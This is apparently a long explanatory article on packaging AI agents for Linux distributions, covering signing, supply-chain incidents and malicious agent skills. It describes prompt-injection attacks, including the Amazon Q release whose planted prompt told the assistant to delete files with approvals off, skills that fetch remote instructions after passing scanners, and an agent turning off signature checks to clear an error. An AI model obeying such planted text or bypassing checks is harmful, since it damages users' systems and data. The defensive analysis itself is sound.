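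Volunteers can get more certainty by replacing the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action in turn, including reading an SSH key, adding a repository and calling the helper with a false service name. Every request should fail. This tests the sandbox, the helper and the polkit rules against the worst requests a model could make, but it doesn't test how well the agent fixes Wi-Fi problems. The script runs in seconds and gives the same result each time.

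The stand-in script also suits Debian's rules. Automated tests for packages in "main", the section that makes up the official distribution, may use only other packages from main and may not download programs. A test that needs a hosted model, or a model that Debian doesn't consider free, would have to run somewhere else.

### Whether model weights count as free software

Before putting a local model in main, Debian would have to decide whether weights are free software when their publisher keeps the training data private. Many models are released this way under a permissive licence.

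In April 2025, the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed settling the matter by general resolution, a binding vote of all Debian developers. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), models released under a free licence but "without original training data or program" would not have met the DFSG, so main couldn't have included them. The proposal left open whether they could go into "non-free", a separate section for software that doesn't meet the guidelines. Eight developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou later withdrew it, so it produced no binding rule.

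Debian's existing practice gives the proposal some support. The project's reviewers already reject PDF manuals and compressed web scripts submitted without their source files, because they want source in the form people prefer to modify. A model's weights are also generated from other files, and without those files nobody outside the company can study what went into the model or rebuild it.

The opposing case relies on the same phrase. It holds that the weights are the form people prefer to modify, because people who adapt a model usually train the finished weights a little further, and hardly anyone would start again from the original data even if they had it. That is a fair description of how people work, but they work this way partly because of cost and because publishers withhold the data. Debian's treatment of other generated files seems closer to Zhou's position.

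Fedora has been more permissive than Debian. Flink (2024) asked Fedora's legal list how to treat pre-trained weights, and a reply suggested classing them as "content", like other material that isn't code. *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, a ticket for Fedora's engineering committee, records the answer that weights are fine to ship if they comply with the licensing policy and work with software in Fedora. So a model could be an ordinary package in Fedora while its future in Debian is uncertain.

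Levsen (2026) reported in *bits from the release team (Debian)* that since May 2026 Debian has kept new packages out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release, if others can't reproduce them. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets exactly the same file. This newer rule doesn't settle the question, because a package that only copies finished weights into place would pass easily, even though nobody had repeated the training. If Debian insisted on training the model itself, its build machines probably couldn't do it.

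For now, the safest way to get an agent into Debian's main section is to package it without a model. Packages in main can't require or recommend a package outside it, so an agent that works only with a model from non-free would have to go into "contrib", the section for free programs that depend on something non-free. An agent that works with many models could go into main and let users choose one.

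The drawback is that users then have to get a model elsewhere. If the agent offers to download one at first start, the user can install a large component that the archive's reviewers never saw with a single "yes", much as with deepin's dialog. Someone on a Fedora mailing list raised a related concern, asking whether the project should tolerate packages that get around its licensing policy through downloads after installation. A maintainer can reduce the risk by including checksums of the models they have tested in the package and having the agent warn the user about any other model.

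Publishing the training data would make a model easier to study and would satisfy Zhou's proposal, but reviewers would still need to test the model's behaviour. They can't read billions of words of training text and predict how the model will respond to a particular line in a log.

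## Signing updates, and how signing has failed

A reviewer reads one version of an agent, but six months later users will probably be running a newer one. Their machines can't evaluate the new code. On Debian and Ubuntu, the package tool APT accepts a new version if it passes a series of checks that start from a digital signature.

The checks rely on hashes as well as signatures. A hash is a checksum like the ones Fedora's reviewers compare, and with a good hash function nobody can construct a second file with the same hash as the first. The archive's administrators sign files with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Debian and Ubuntu machines come with their archive's public keys installed.

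### From the signed index to the package

Ubuntu's documentation describes the chain of checks, which Ubuntu inherited from Debian. The archive publishes a signed index called InRelease, which lists the hashes of several larger files, including the Packages files. The Packages files describe the packages available for each type of processor and give each package's file name and hash. APT checks the signature on the index, then the hash of the Packages file, then the hash of the package itself, so one signature can cover thousands of packages.

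Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt* gives sample entries for a package called uqm. The index lists a Packages file of 3,453 bytes whose hash starts with 6b05b3. The Packages file lists a uqm package of 580,558 bytes whose hash starts with 864ec6. The sample uses MD5, an old hash function. Current archives use stronger ones, such as SHA-256, in the same way.

Suppose an attacker controls a mirror, one of the many servers that hold copies of the archive, and adds malicious code to the uqm package.

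| What the attacker changes | Why APT rejects it |
|---|---|
| The package | Its hash no longer matches 864ec6… in the Packages file. |
| The package and its entry in the Packages file | The package matches its entry, but the hash of the Packages file no longer matches 6b05b3… in the index. |
| The package, the Packages file and the index | All the hashes agree, but the archive's signature no longer matches the index. |
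| All three, plus a new signature from the attacker's own key | The signature matches the index, but the machine doesn't trust the key. |

To succeed, an attacker has to steal the archive's private key or get malicious code into the package before the archive signs the index. Users therefore don't have to trust the mirrors or even encrypt their connections to them.

The chain protects only packages that go through it. According to Ubuntu, APT runs the checks when a user installs a package by name, but not when the user gives it a package file already on the disk. A few settings also turn the checks off, such as marking a repository as "Trusted". An agent with root privileges could bypass the checks either way with a single command. If a distribution lets its agent install packages only from the official archive, it should also block local package files and keep the agent from editing APT's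 settings or its trusted keys.

### What a valid signature proves

When all the checks pass, the user knows that someone with access to the archive's private key signed the index, and that the package is exactly the one the archive listed. Ubuntu's manual page for APT's signature checks says that trusting an archive means trusting the people who run it, and warns that this doesn't guarantee the packages are free of malicious code.

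Ubuntu's documentation also claims that "not even the Ubuntu Archive can distribute malicious software". This is fair if it refers to the servers that distribute finished packages, because other systems create the signatures, but signing doesn't stop software that was already malicious when it was signed. In 2024, for example, Debian's unstable branch carried correctly signed packages that contained the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool.

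A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the source either. A machine that trusts an archive's key will accept fixes from that archive whether or not a person has read the code. Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports*, published in November 2026, describes an archive of AI-driven fixes for users who find that human review and extended testing take too long.

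The machine that builds a package could also be compromised. An Ubuntu developer signs the source code and uploads it, and Canonical's build service, Launchpad, compiles it. The archive then signs an index that lists the finished package. Neither signature proves that the finished package came from that source, so malware on a build machine could add code during compilation.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the index is up to date. A hostile mirror could keep serving last month's index, correctly signed, so that users miss a fix for a flaw in their agent. Some archives put an expiry date in the index to limit how long this can go on.

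### The 2008 intrusions at Fedora and Red Hat

On 12 August 2008, a scheduled task failed on one of Fedora's servers and sent the administrators an error message. They investigated and found that someone had replaced software on the machine. Frields (2009) gave the project's final account seven months later in *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion*.

The intruder had copied an administrator's SSH private key, a file used to log in to servers, from a computer outside Fedora's infrastructure. The key had no passphrase, so anyone with the file could use it. Fedora believed the intruder had the administrator's password too.

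With this access, the intruder installed altered versions of openssh, which handles remote logins, and rpm, Fedora's package tool. Fedora signs each package individually, and the signing key was on a system the intruder could reach. A passphrase protected the key, but the altered programs could have captured that passphrase the next time someone signed a package.

Fedora was lucky with the timing. Its administrators had last signed packages about seven hours before the intruder installed the altered openssh, and the altered rpm had been in place for only 19 minutes when the task failed. An LWN reader called the discovery a fluke. A Fedora contributor agreed and said this was one reason the project had since added more monitoring.

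Fedora concluded that the intruder never obtained the passphrase, but it replaced the signing key anyway. In Frields (2008), *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, the project explained that many third-party mirrors distribute its packages and warned that users might have to take steps themselves to switch keys. Fedora also rebuilt its infrastructure almost from scratch and began requiring administrators to put passphrases on their private keys.

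A passphrase protects a signing key if someone copies the key file. It protects less against an agent running in the maintainer's own account, because the agent may be able to use a key that the maintainer has already unlocked.

Red Hat found a worse intrusion into its own systems at about the same time. Computerworld reported that the intruder had signed a small number of OpenSSH packages for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Fedora and Red Hat used different signing keys, but Dulaunoy (2008), in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, thought the signed packages contradicted Fedora's statement that its passphrase was safe.

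A customer's machine would have accepted the intruder's packages because their signatures were genuine. Red Hat was "highly confident" that none had gone out through its official update service, and issued its alert mainly for people who got packages elsewhere. If that was right, customers were safe because the intruder couldn't get the packages into the update service. An archive that keeps its signing and publishing systems separate gives users similar protection, since an intruder would have to break into both.

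### Linux Mint's replaced images in 2016

People installing a distribution for the first time usually download an image, a single file containing the whole system. On 20 February 2016, attackers changed the download links on Linux Mint's website to point to an image with a backdoor. Hundreds of users downloaded it, according to CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*.

The attackers got in through WordPress, the software that ran Linux Mint's website, according to the project's notice and replies to readers from its leader, Clement Lefebvre. A few days later, Lefebvre said the project had also found backdoors on its forum and suspected lax file permissions. Only people who used the website's links to download the Cinnamon edition of version 17.3 could have received an altered copy. Torrents and Mint's package repositories were unaffected.

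These users were relying on the website, which listed each image's MD5 hash so that people could check their downloads. But an attacker who controls a page can change the hashes along with the links. Lefebvre said the project heard about the attack quickly because its hashes were in many places and people noticed they didn't match. The links then changed a second time. A reader downloading several images at once noticed a strange address, and Lefebvre took the server down.

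Some readers blamed MD5 or the lack of an encrypted connection. MD5 is weak, but the practical attacks on it produce two new files with the same hash, and the Mint attackers would have needed a file whose hash matched that of an existing image. Lefebvre pointed out that encryption would have delivered "the exact same hacked information". A signature would have helped, and a mirror did carry signed hashes, but users had to find them and check them by hand. One reader spent a couple of hours trying to install the bad image and admitted to not checking even its MD5 hash.

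Existing users were safer because their package manager verified signatures automatically, as Lee explained in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*. New users didn't have this protection, because the public keys a machine trusts come with the image. Whoever makes a false image can include a false key, and every later update signed with that key will pass verification.

After the attack, Lefebvre planned to run separate services on separate servers, so that a break-in through WordPress would not reach the others, and to add encryption to the website. People who install an agent by copying a command from a vendor's website are in a similar position to Mint's new users. A distribution that packages the agent can spare them that risk if their original image was genuine.

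### Debian's weak keys, 2006 to 2008

In the third case, Debian's signatures worked as intended, but the signed package contained a serious flaw. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced that Debian had broken the random number generator in its package of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt data and create keys. Debian had introduced the flaw when it changed the upstream code.

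Keys are secure only if nobody can guess the random numbers used to generate them. Debian's change had removed almost all the randomness, leaving little except the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. At the time, there were normally at most 32,768 possible IDs, so an attacker had at most that many keys to try for a given type and size of key on a given type of processor. At ten attempts per second, trying them all would take less than an hour.

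The first flawed version entered Debian's unstable branch on 17 September 2006 and later reached the stable release. Luciano Bello discovered the problem, and Debian published its advisory on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months after the upload. Anyone could have read the change during that time, because Debian keeps its alterations separate from the upstream files. This openness made the discovery possible but didn't ensure that someone with the right expertise would look.

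Debian told users to install the fixed package and replace every key that the flawed versions had created, including those for SSH logins and private networks. It also published a tool for detecting weak keys. DSA, a type of digital signature, uses a secret random number each time it signs, so DSA keys created on other systems also needed replacing if they had been used to sign on a flawed one. Machines that didn't run Debian were also at risk if someone had copied weak keys onto them.

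GnuPG, which Debian used for signing, had its own random number generator, so the OpenSSL flaw didn't affect its keys. APT correctly verified and installed the flawed OpenSSL package. An agent's privileged helper could fail in the same way if a well-meaning maintainer changed one line of its permission check and the archive signed the result.

### Reproducible builds

Two people who build the same source often get slightly different files, because the compiler or packaging tools record details such as the build time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. Developers have to remove or fix these differences to make the build reproducible before comparing hashes is useful.

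If three volunteers rebuild an agent's helper on their own machines and all get the same hash as the archive, an attacker who tampered with the archive's build would have had to tamper with their builds in exactly the same way. If the hashes differ, someone has to find out whether the cause is an attack or just a timestamp left in the build.

With reproducible builds, anyone could have compared the OpenSSH packages that the intruder signed at Red Hat with packages rebuilt from the official source. The two would not have matched, which would have exposed the alteration despite the valid signatures. But reproducibility would not have prevented Debian's weak keys, because anyone who rebuilt the flawed source would have got the same flawed package.

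Debian's rule that new packages must be reproducible protects an agent's first entry into testing, but APT doesn't normally check whether anyone has reproduced a package before installing it. Users still depend on volunteers to rebuild packages and report any differences. Those rebuilds don't cover models or skills that the agent downloads itself.

### Public logs of signed releases

If someone steals an archive's signing key, they can sign a special index for one victim and show everyone else the normal one. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list that the operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The archive would record each signed index in the log, and APT would reject any index without proof that it was logged.

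The log combines its entries' hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the server needs to send only about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses can compare the final hash to check that the operator shows everyone the same list.

Someone also has to watch the log, because the thief could add the false index to it and APT would then accept the proof. The archive's administrators would notice an entry they hadn't made only if they or an automatic monitor were checking. With a monitored log, Red Hat's intruder would have had to either leave a public record of the signed packages or have customers' machines reject them. For Linux Mint, a log would have helped only those who checked their image against it.

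Debian was still comparing logging systems in late 2025. In the mailing list thread *Hard Rust requirements from May onward* (2025), Philipp Kern said he had been looking into Sigstore, which is widely used, but that it was "in flux". Levsen had a "gut feeling" that Sigsum, a simpler system, would suit Debian better. Another developer saw no reason to avoid supporting both, apart from the added complexity. That complexity matters for a volunteer project because an unavailable or misconfigured log could stop everyone's updates.

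### Several signatures and better-protected keys

An archive could require more than one signature on each index. Suppose it has three keys and APT requires signatures from any two. Using made-up numbers, if each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.03%. If all three keys are on the same server, the chance is still about 1%. The benefit depends on different people keeping the keys in different places.

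Requiring two signatures is different from accepting any one of several, which archives do so that they can change keys without breaking updates. According to the Debian Wiki, Debian signed its index with both its old and new keys in January 2006. APT was supposed to accept either, but a bug made it require both, so machines without the new key treated the archive as untrusted. If Debian ever requires two signatures on purpose, it will have to distribute the second key well in advance.

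Signing also faces practical obstacles. In a Debian mailing list discussion (2025), developers were still working out a signing design. One participant suggested putting several signatures in an extra file, perhaps called "SigRelease". Another warned that the programs that sign and verify the file would have to agree on exactly what each signature covers. Small installation tools also need a verification method that is available everywhere.

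A project can also keep its signing key in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the key. This stops a thief from copying the key and using it for years. It may not stop an intruder who controls the connected server from using the device to sign a malicious package, so someone still needs to approve each request or at least check a record of the requests.

Canonical says Ubuntu 26.10 can use several kinds of cryptographic token, including for newer signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Administrators therefore have the software they need, but Ubuntu's own archive keys aren't necessarily stored in such a device. Debian has used a cheaper protection, an offline key for signing stable releases. Debian Wiki's *Ditching OpenPGP, a new approach to signing APT repositories* proposes going further by signing a release that won't change with a one-time key, which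 the archive then destroys so that nobody can steal it later. It also proposes that APT stop accepting older signing keys as soon as it encounters a newer one.

### Ubuntu's move to Sequoia PGP

Canonical announced that Sequoia PGP had replaced GnuPG for checking the archive's signature in Ubuntu 26.10, released in October 2026. Rudra (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 Will Have a Rust-based GnuPG Replacement*, found both programs on a development version, where the usual GnuPG commands still ran GnuPG. The two accounts are compatible because APT can use Sequoia's verification tool, sqv, while GnuPG remains the default for everything else.

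Three former GnuPG developers started Sequoia in 2017. They wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This is useful in a verifier, which has to process files from strangers before establishing whether they can be trusted.

The change took longer than planned. Ubuntu's developers wanted sqv in versions 25.10 and 26.04, and Debian had already added support for it to APT in 2025. Penner (2026) reviewed the package for Ubuntu in March 2026 and found it well made, but said it needed a separate security review because it handles cryptography.

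Canonical calls the result "post-quantum ready". A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key in older systems such as RSA, and then forge signatures. In January 2026, Ubuntu's archive keys were still 4096-bit RSA. A new verifier doesn't protect those keys, so the archive also has to sign with a quantum-resistant key. Machines eventually have to refuse indexes that have only an RSA signature, because an attacker could forge it.

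Sequoia has already made some checks stricter. Before a cut-off on 1 February 2026, Debian 13 users got warnings when a repository's key relied on SHA-1, an outdated hash function (Prokop, 2026). APT's developers are also retiring P-256, a common type of signing key. According to Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.9 Package Manager Updates Cryptographic Policies* (2026), the December version in Debian unstable rejects P-256 keys when APT uses GnuPG, and the same rule will apply to Sequoia from 15 March 2027.

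Each time a distribution tightens its signing requirements, updates from some outside repositories will break until their owners create new keys. Users may then ask an agent to fix the error, and the quickest way to clear it is to turn off signature checking. A distribution should therefore have its agent explain the problem and leave the check on.

Sequoia wouldn't have prevented any of the three historical failures. The intruder at Red Hat made valid signatures with the company's own key, so a better verifier would still have accepted them. Linux Mint's new users downloaded a fake image before any automatic check could run, and that image could have included its own verifier. Debian's OpenSSL package was exactly what its maintainer had uploaded, so the best protection would have been for a second person who understood random number generators to read the change before the archive accepted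 it.

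## Controlling changes to the agent's model, instructions and add-ons

The archive's signature covers the files in a package, but an agent's behaviour also depends on things that may be outside it. In the version of Omarchy that It's FOSS tried, for example, the crash watcher's skill comes with the system, but the user picks the agent, whose model normally runs on a provider's servers. Omarchy's developers could test the skill carefully with Claude and Gemini and still not know how either would respond to it a month later.

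### The parts of an agent that can change

Most agents consist of the parts below, though few use both a local and a hosted model. For a snap, the Snap Store's signature replaces the archive's.

| Part | Who can change it | Does the distribution's signature cover it? | Would the user notice a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The upstream developer and the package's maintainer | Yes, if it comes from the archive. No, if it comes from npm or updates itself. | Perhaps, from the version number |
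| System instructions | The upstream developer, or the vendor if the program fetches them from a server | Only if they are in the package | Rarely |
| Skills | Their authors, and anyone who can write to the skills folder, possibly including the agent | Only if the distribution packages them | Rarely |
| MCP tools | The developer of a local server or the operator of a remote one | Yes for a packaged local server, no for a remote one | Only if the agent program points out new or altered tools |
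| Local weights | The model's publisher and whoever packages it | Yes, if the package contains the weights or their hash | Perhaps, from a download of several gigabytes |
| Hosted model | The provider, at any time | No | Only if the agent starts to behave differently |

An MCP server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads as part of its prompt. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues point out that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and cite earlier research on attacks that change the descriptions in an update. They also cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa voice skills, in which developers could change the part hosted on their own servers even after Amazon had approved the skill. The operator of a remote MCP server can likewise change its tools after they have been approved.

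A change to one part can also expose a weakness in another. Suppose a skill includes the instruction "restart the service if it stops responding". An agent might ask the user first when running one model, but restart the service immediately after an upgrade to the next. The skill's text and hash have not changed, so checking them would not reveal the difference. Maintainers therefore need to test the combination that users will run.

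### Hosted models and inference snaps

An agent that uses a hosted model sends its prompt and the model's name to the provider over the internet. The provider decides which weights to use for that name, and can replace them, add its own instructions, or adjust the filters that check requests and answers. These changes don't alter any files on the user's machine, so APT has nothing to verify and the agent's version number stays the same.

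A provider that makes its model more resistant to prompt injection can protect all users within hours. But the same change could make the model worse at reading Wi-Fi logs, and the distribution couldn't delay or reverse the change because it wouldn't arrive as a distribution update. Some providers offer dated model names that are meant to always refer to the same model. Users have to trust the provider on this because they don't have the weights and so can't check their hash. The provider can still withdraw the model.

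An inference snap stores the model's weights in a file on the user's computer. The weights change only when a new version of the snap arrives, so maintainers can test the exact file that users will run. In the discussion under *The future of AI in Ubuntu*, Seager said that one reason for investing in these snaps was better control over "what the model does at runtime".

Snaps update automatically, however, so a new model could arrive overnight unless someone has postponed updates. Canonical also plans to keep up with the latest model releases and to offer more versions optimised for particular hardware. Two people who type the same installation command may therefore get different weights. Versions that compress a model's weights by different amounts can give different answers, so a test on one laptop doesn't fully cover another.

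A user who keeps the same weights for a year will also miss a year of improvements, and Seager expects small local models to start closing the gap with larger ones.

### How a harmful prompt got into Amazon Q

The July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant mentioned in Shah's paper, shows how a harmful instruction can go out in an official release. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, keeps the source code of the assistant's editor extension on GitHub, where outsiders could propose changes that AWS's build service ran automatically. According to a notice from AWS (2025), an intruder used such a proposal to copy an access token for the code repository out of the build service's memory. The token had broader permissions than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and the intruder used it to add code to the extension.

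Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the attack from public records. On 13 July the intruder saved the harmful prompt in a separate file. Twenty minutes later, they changed the packaging script to fetch that file, but only when Amazon built a real release, so tests wouldn't reveal it. Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July at 20:29 UTC and a clean version, 1.85.0, on 19 July at 03:58 UTC, so the bad version was the newest available for about 31 and a half hours.

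The prompt directed the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, and the code around it was meant to start the assistant with its approval prompts turned off. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from executing, whereas Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. AWS told SC Media that no customer resources were affected (*Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt*, 2025). The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times by then, but that figure doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0.

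The intruder said they had deliberately made the prompt defective to see whether Amazon would admit to the breach. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the risk of wiped computers to be low, but the intruder said they could have done much more damage. This is plausible, since someone who can add broken code to a release can usually add working code.

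AWS published its notice on 23 July, the day 404 Media broke the story and four days after the clean release. AWS asked users to remove every copy of the bad version, 1.84.0, including copies inside other products, and gave its hash so they could identify it.

A distribution that built the extension from source on machines without internet access would have blocked the download of the prompt. But if a maintainer had repackaged Amazon's prebuilt file, the archive's signature would have covered the prompt too.

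### The Nx attack and AI tools already on the machine

Nx, a tool for building software, has about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a flaw in the project's automated checks to steal its npm publishing token and publish malicious versions of Nx. These stayed available for four hours, according to the project's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. The malware searched people's computers for passwords, keys and other secrets, and tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, to help.

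The Nx supply chain attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to figures from the security firm Wiz in SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack*. The attackers then used the stolen credentials to get into 480 GitHub accounts and make over 6,700 private repositories public. GitGuardian, another security firm, counted 10,767 repositories. About half the victims had an AI tool, but Wiz found that AI sent out data in fewer than a quarter of cases, so the attack did most of its damage without AI.

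npm removed the packages and revoked the project's tokens, while GitHub took the leaked repositories offline. Nx stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and a person now has to approve each release with a second form of authentication.

The malicious packages also lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. Its absence helped the Nx team recognise them as fakes, but npm had installed them anyway because it doesn't require provenance. APT normally refuses packages from an archive whose index has no valid signature. A distribution that adds provenance checks for its agents should likewise block packages that lack it.

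The attack also matters when deciding whether to install an agent that is off by default. If other programs can still run the agent's command, malware can use the agent even on machines whose owners have never used it. Turning the agent off should therefore disable the command as well as hide the button.

### Skills as an unsigned software channel

A skill can be a single text file, but it can also include scripts, which may depend on other packages. The agent first reads a short description of every available skill, then loads the full text of one that seems relevant. Scripts usually run with the user's permissions. In practice, a skill is software, but most people get skills from public collections that have nothing like the signed chain that protects ordinary packages. When Red Hat published its advice on skills in March 2026, it knew of no widely known effort to sign them. At the end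 of May, signing was still a proposal at ClawHub, the public collection for the OpenClaw assistant.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) checked 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, about 0.2%. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenClaw, reported that ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%. In the largest count, the security company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills between March and May and found over 3,000 malicious ones, also about 0.3%.

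These rates are surprisingly close, given the different methods. The shares of skills labelled "suspicious" differ much more, at about 3% for ESET and 38% for ClawHub. ClawHub's label covers many skills that require a lot of power but show no sign of bad intent, so it is a poor measure of how many attackers there are. An early audit of ClawHub by Koi Research, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. Malicious skills can evidently make up a large part of a collection while it is small.

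Even a low rate can affect many people. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so a user who read such a skill carefully on the day they installed it would have found nothing wrong.

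Scanning does not reliably keep malicious skills out of a collection. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven collections, and 262 of them were in three collections that claimed to have security checks. At ClawHub, three scanners examined every skill, but 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub called malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 7% of them. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. They do suggest that a collection needs more than one kind of scanner.

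An attacker can also keep the harmful part out of the skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by AIR, a security firm. AIR's harmless skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the firm's own count, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill sent agents to a web address for further instructions, and that AIR changed the content at that address after the skill had passed its checks. Hoppe cautions that AIR sells security products, but the weakness doesn't depend on AIR's count. The skill's file never changed, so a signature or a recorded hash would have matched every time.

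Red Hat recommends that only authorised people be able to change skill files and that the system log their changes. It advises users to read a skill's code, or at least scan it for malware, and to repeat the check for every new version. It also recommends requiring signatures where available, running scripts in a sandbox with limited internet access, and never giving the agent more permissions than the user has.

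A distribution can apply most of this for its users by packaging a small set of skills itself. The archive's signature then covers them, a maintainer reads each update, and the files can belong to root so that an agent running as the user can't rewrite its own instructions. The distribution should also refuse skills that, like AIR's, fetch instructions from the web. Users will have far fewer skills to choose from, and some will go to a public collection for the rest.

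Red Hat also suggests an experimental setting called "allowed-tools", which limits the tools available to the agent, though not every agent supports it. The setting reduces the harm from a planted instruction but doesn't make the agent less likely to follow it. Because the setting is part of the skill, a malicious author could list every tool. The limit would protect users better if the distribution set it.

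A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could carry out a malicious action in some configuration. The researchers deliberately searched for such configurations, so ordinary users would encounter them less often. Maintainers should still check how much power a skill gives the agent, as well as whether its author seems trustworthy.

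### An update procedure and what it costs

A distribution can manage these changes in five steps. The first is to pin versions by listing the exact version of every part and installing only those. For a hosted model, the closest equivalent is to request it by a dated name. Pinning takes little work to set up, but someone then has to watch for new releases of each part, because fixes are no longer installed automatically.

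Next, maintainers record a hash of every file, including skills and weights. A computer can hash a 20-gigabyte model in a minute or so. A remote MCP server provides no file to hash, but the agent program can save the server's list of tools and their descriptions and stop if either changes. This will cause some false alarms, such as when a developer corrects a spelling mistake. It also won't detect a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same.

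The third step, which takes the most machine time, is to rerun a fixed set of behavioural tests whenever any part changes. Suppose there are ten scenarios, such as a broken web server or a log with a planted instruction, and each run takes three minutes. At 300 runs per scenario, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1%, the full set takes 150 hours of machine time. The maintainers would have to repeat it for each version of the weights.

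A shorter set of 20 runs per scenario takes ten hours, so one machine could finish it overnight. If an update makes the agent fail a scenario 10% of the time, 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching at least one failure. At a 1% failure rate, the chance is only 18%. The short set is enough to catch large changes, and maintainers could save the long one for a new model. With a hosted model, they would have no update to trigger a test, so they would need to run the short set on a schedule and pay the provider for each run.

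The update then goes to a few machines before the rest. If a distribution's agent has 100,000 users and 1% of them get the update first, it reaches 1,000 machines early. A fault that affects one machine in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing on at least one of these. But if only one affected user in ten reports it, the chance that the maintainers hear about it is 18%. Automatic reporting would help, but many Linux users object to it, and an agent's records can contain private data. Volunteers who agree to test early and send reports are a better first group than people chosen at random, though their machines are probably less typical.

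Finally, the distribution keeps the previous version so that users can return to it. For a program or skill this takes almost no space, but for a 20-gigabyte model it doubles the storage. The older version may also have a known security flaw, so the agent shouldn't be able to switch back. With a hosted model, only the provider can restore the earlier version.

### When waiting is the greater risk

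A two-day wait before installing new releases would have protected users from both the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, because neither project's bad versions stayed available as the newest release for that long. The delay works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait, and it leaves known flaws unpatched for two more days.

Amazon Q also provides an example of that risk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed commands hidden in a project's configuration files to run when a user opened the project and chose to trust it. According to SC Media, researchers told AWS about the flaw on 20 April 2026 and AWS released a fix on 12 May. AWS published its notice on 23 June. A distribution could have tested the fix for two days and still shipped it well before the notice, but if it had pinned the old version and forgotten to update it, its users would have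 been left with a publicly documented flaw.

Security fixes therefore need a faster route than new features. Maintainers could run the short tests, give the fix to the first group for a few hours and then release it to everyone. They should also keep fixes separate from model changes where upstream allows it, because a small change to the program needs much less testing than new weights. An attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone at the distribution should read the change before it takes the faster route.

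If nobody is available to read it, the distribution can switch the agent off until someone is. Disabling the kernel or a web browser because of a flaw would be drastic, but most people can use their computers for a weekend without an agent.

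## Takeovers of trusted accounts and abandoned packages

Anyone who reviews a change before release also has to judge the person who sent it. The intruders at Red Hat and Linux Mint broke into servers, but an attacker doesn't need to do that after getting hold of an account that is already allowed to make changes. In 2024, a maintainer of the compression tool xz put a backdoor into its official releases. In 2026, strangers adopted well over a thousand abandoned packages in the AUR, and an AI agent used the account of a long-standing Fedora contributor.

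None of the affected packages was an AI agent for users. The Fedora case did involve an agent, but it sent bug reports and code to the people who make the distribution. However, all three takeovers used ordinary ways of getting code into a package, and a packaged agent would depend on the same ones.

### How the xz attacker became a maintainer

Nearly every Linux machine has xz's library, liblzma, because many other programs use it to compress data. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for more than a decade, mostly alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch to the project's mailing list, and then sent more patches that were useful.

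In spring 2022, people with no known history in the project began pressuring Collin. One, using the name Jigar Kumar, complained that patches waited too long and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Another, Dennis Ens, suggested handing over part of the work. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many people now suspect that Kumar and Ens were working with Tan, or were the same person, but nobody has proved it.

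Tan could change the code directly by the beginning of 2023 and was preparing releases by March. Tan became the project's main contact for a Google service that tests open source programs for bugs, and later got the service to stop testing a feature that the backdoor would use.

In February 2024, Tan added two test files containing hidden malicious code. Developers use damaged files to test how compression tools handle errors, so the unreadable data didn't look strange. Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February. The source archive that distributions downloaded contained a build script that was missing from the public repository. When someone built a Debian or Fedora-style package for an ordinary 64-bit PC, this script extracted the hidden code and added it to liblzma.

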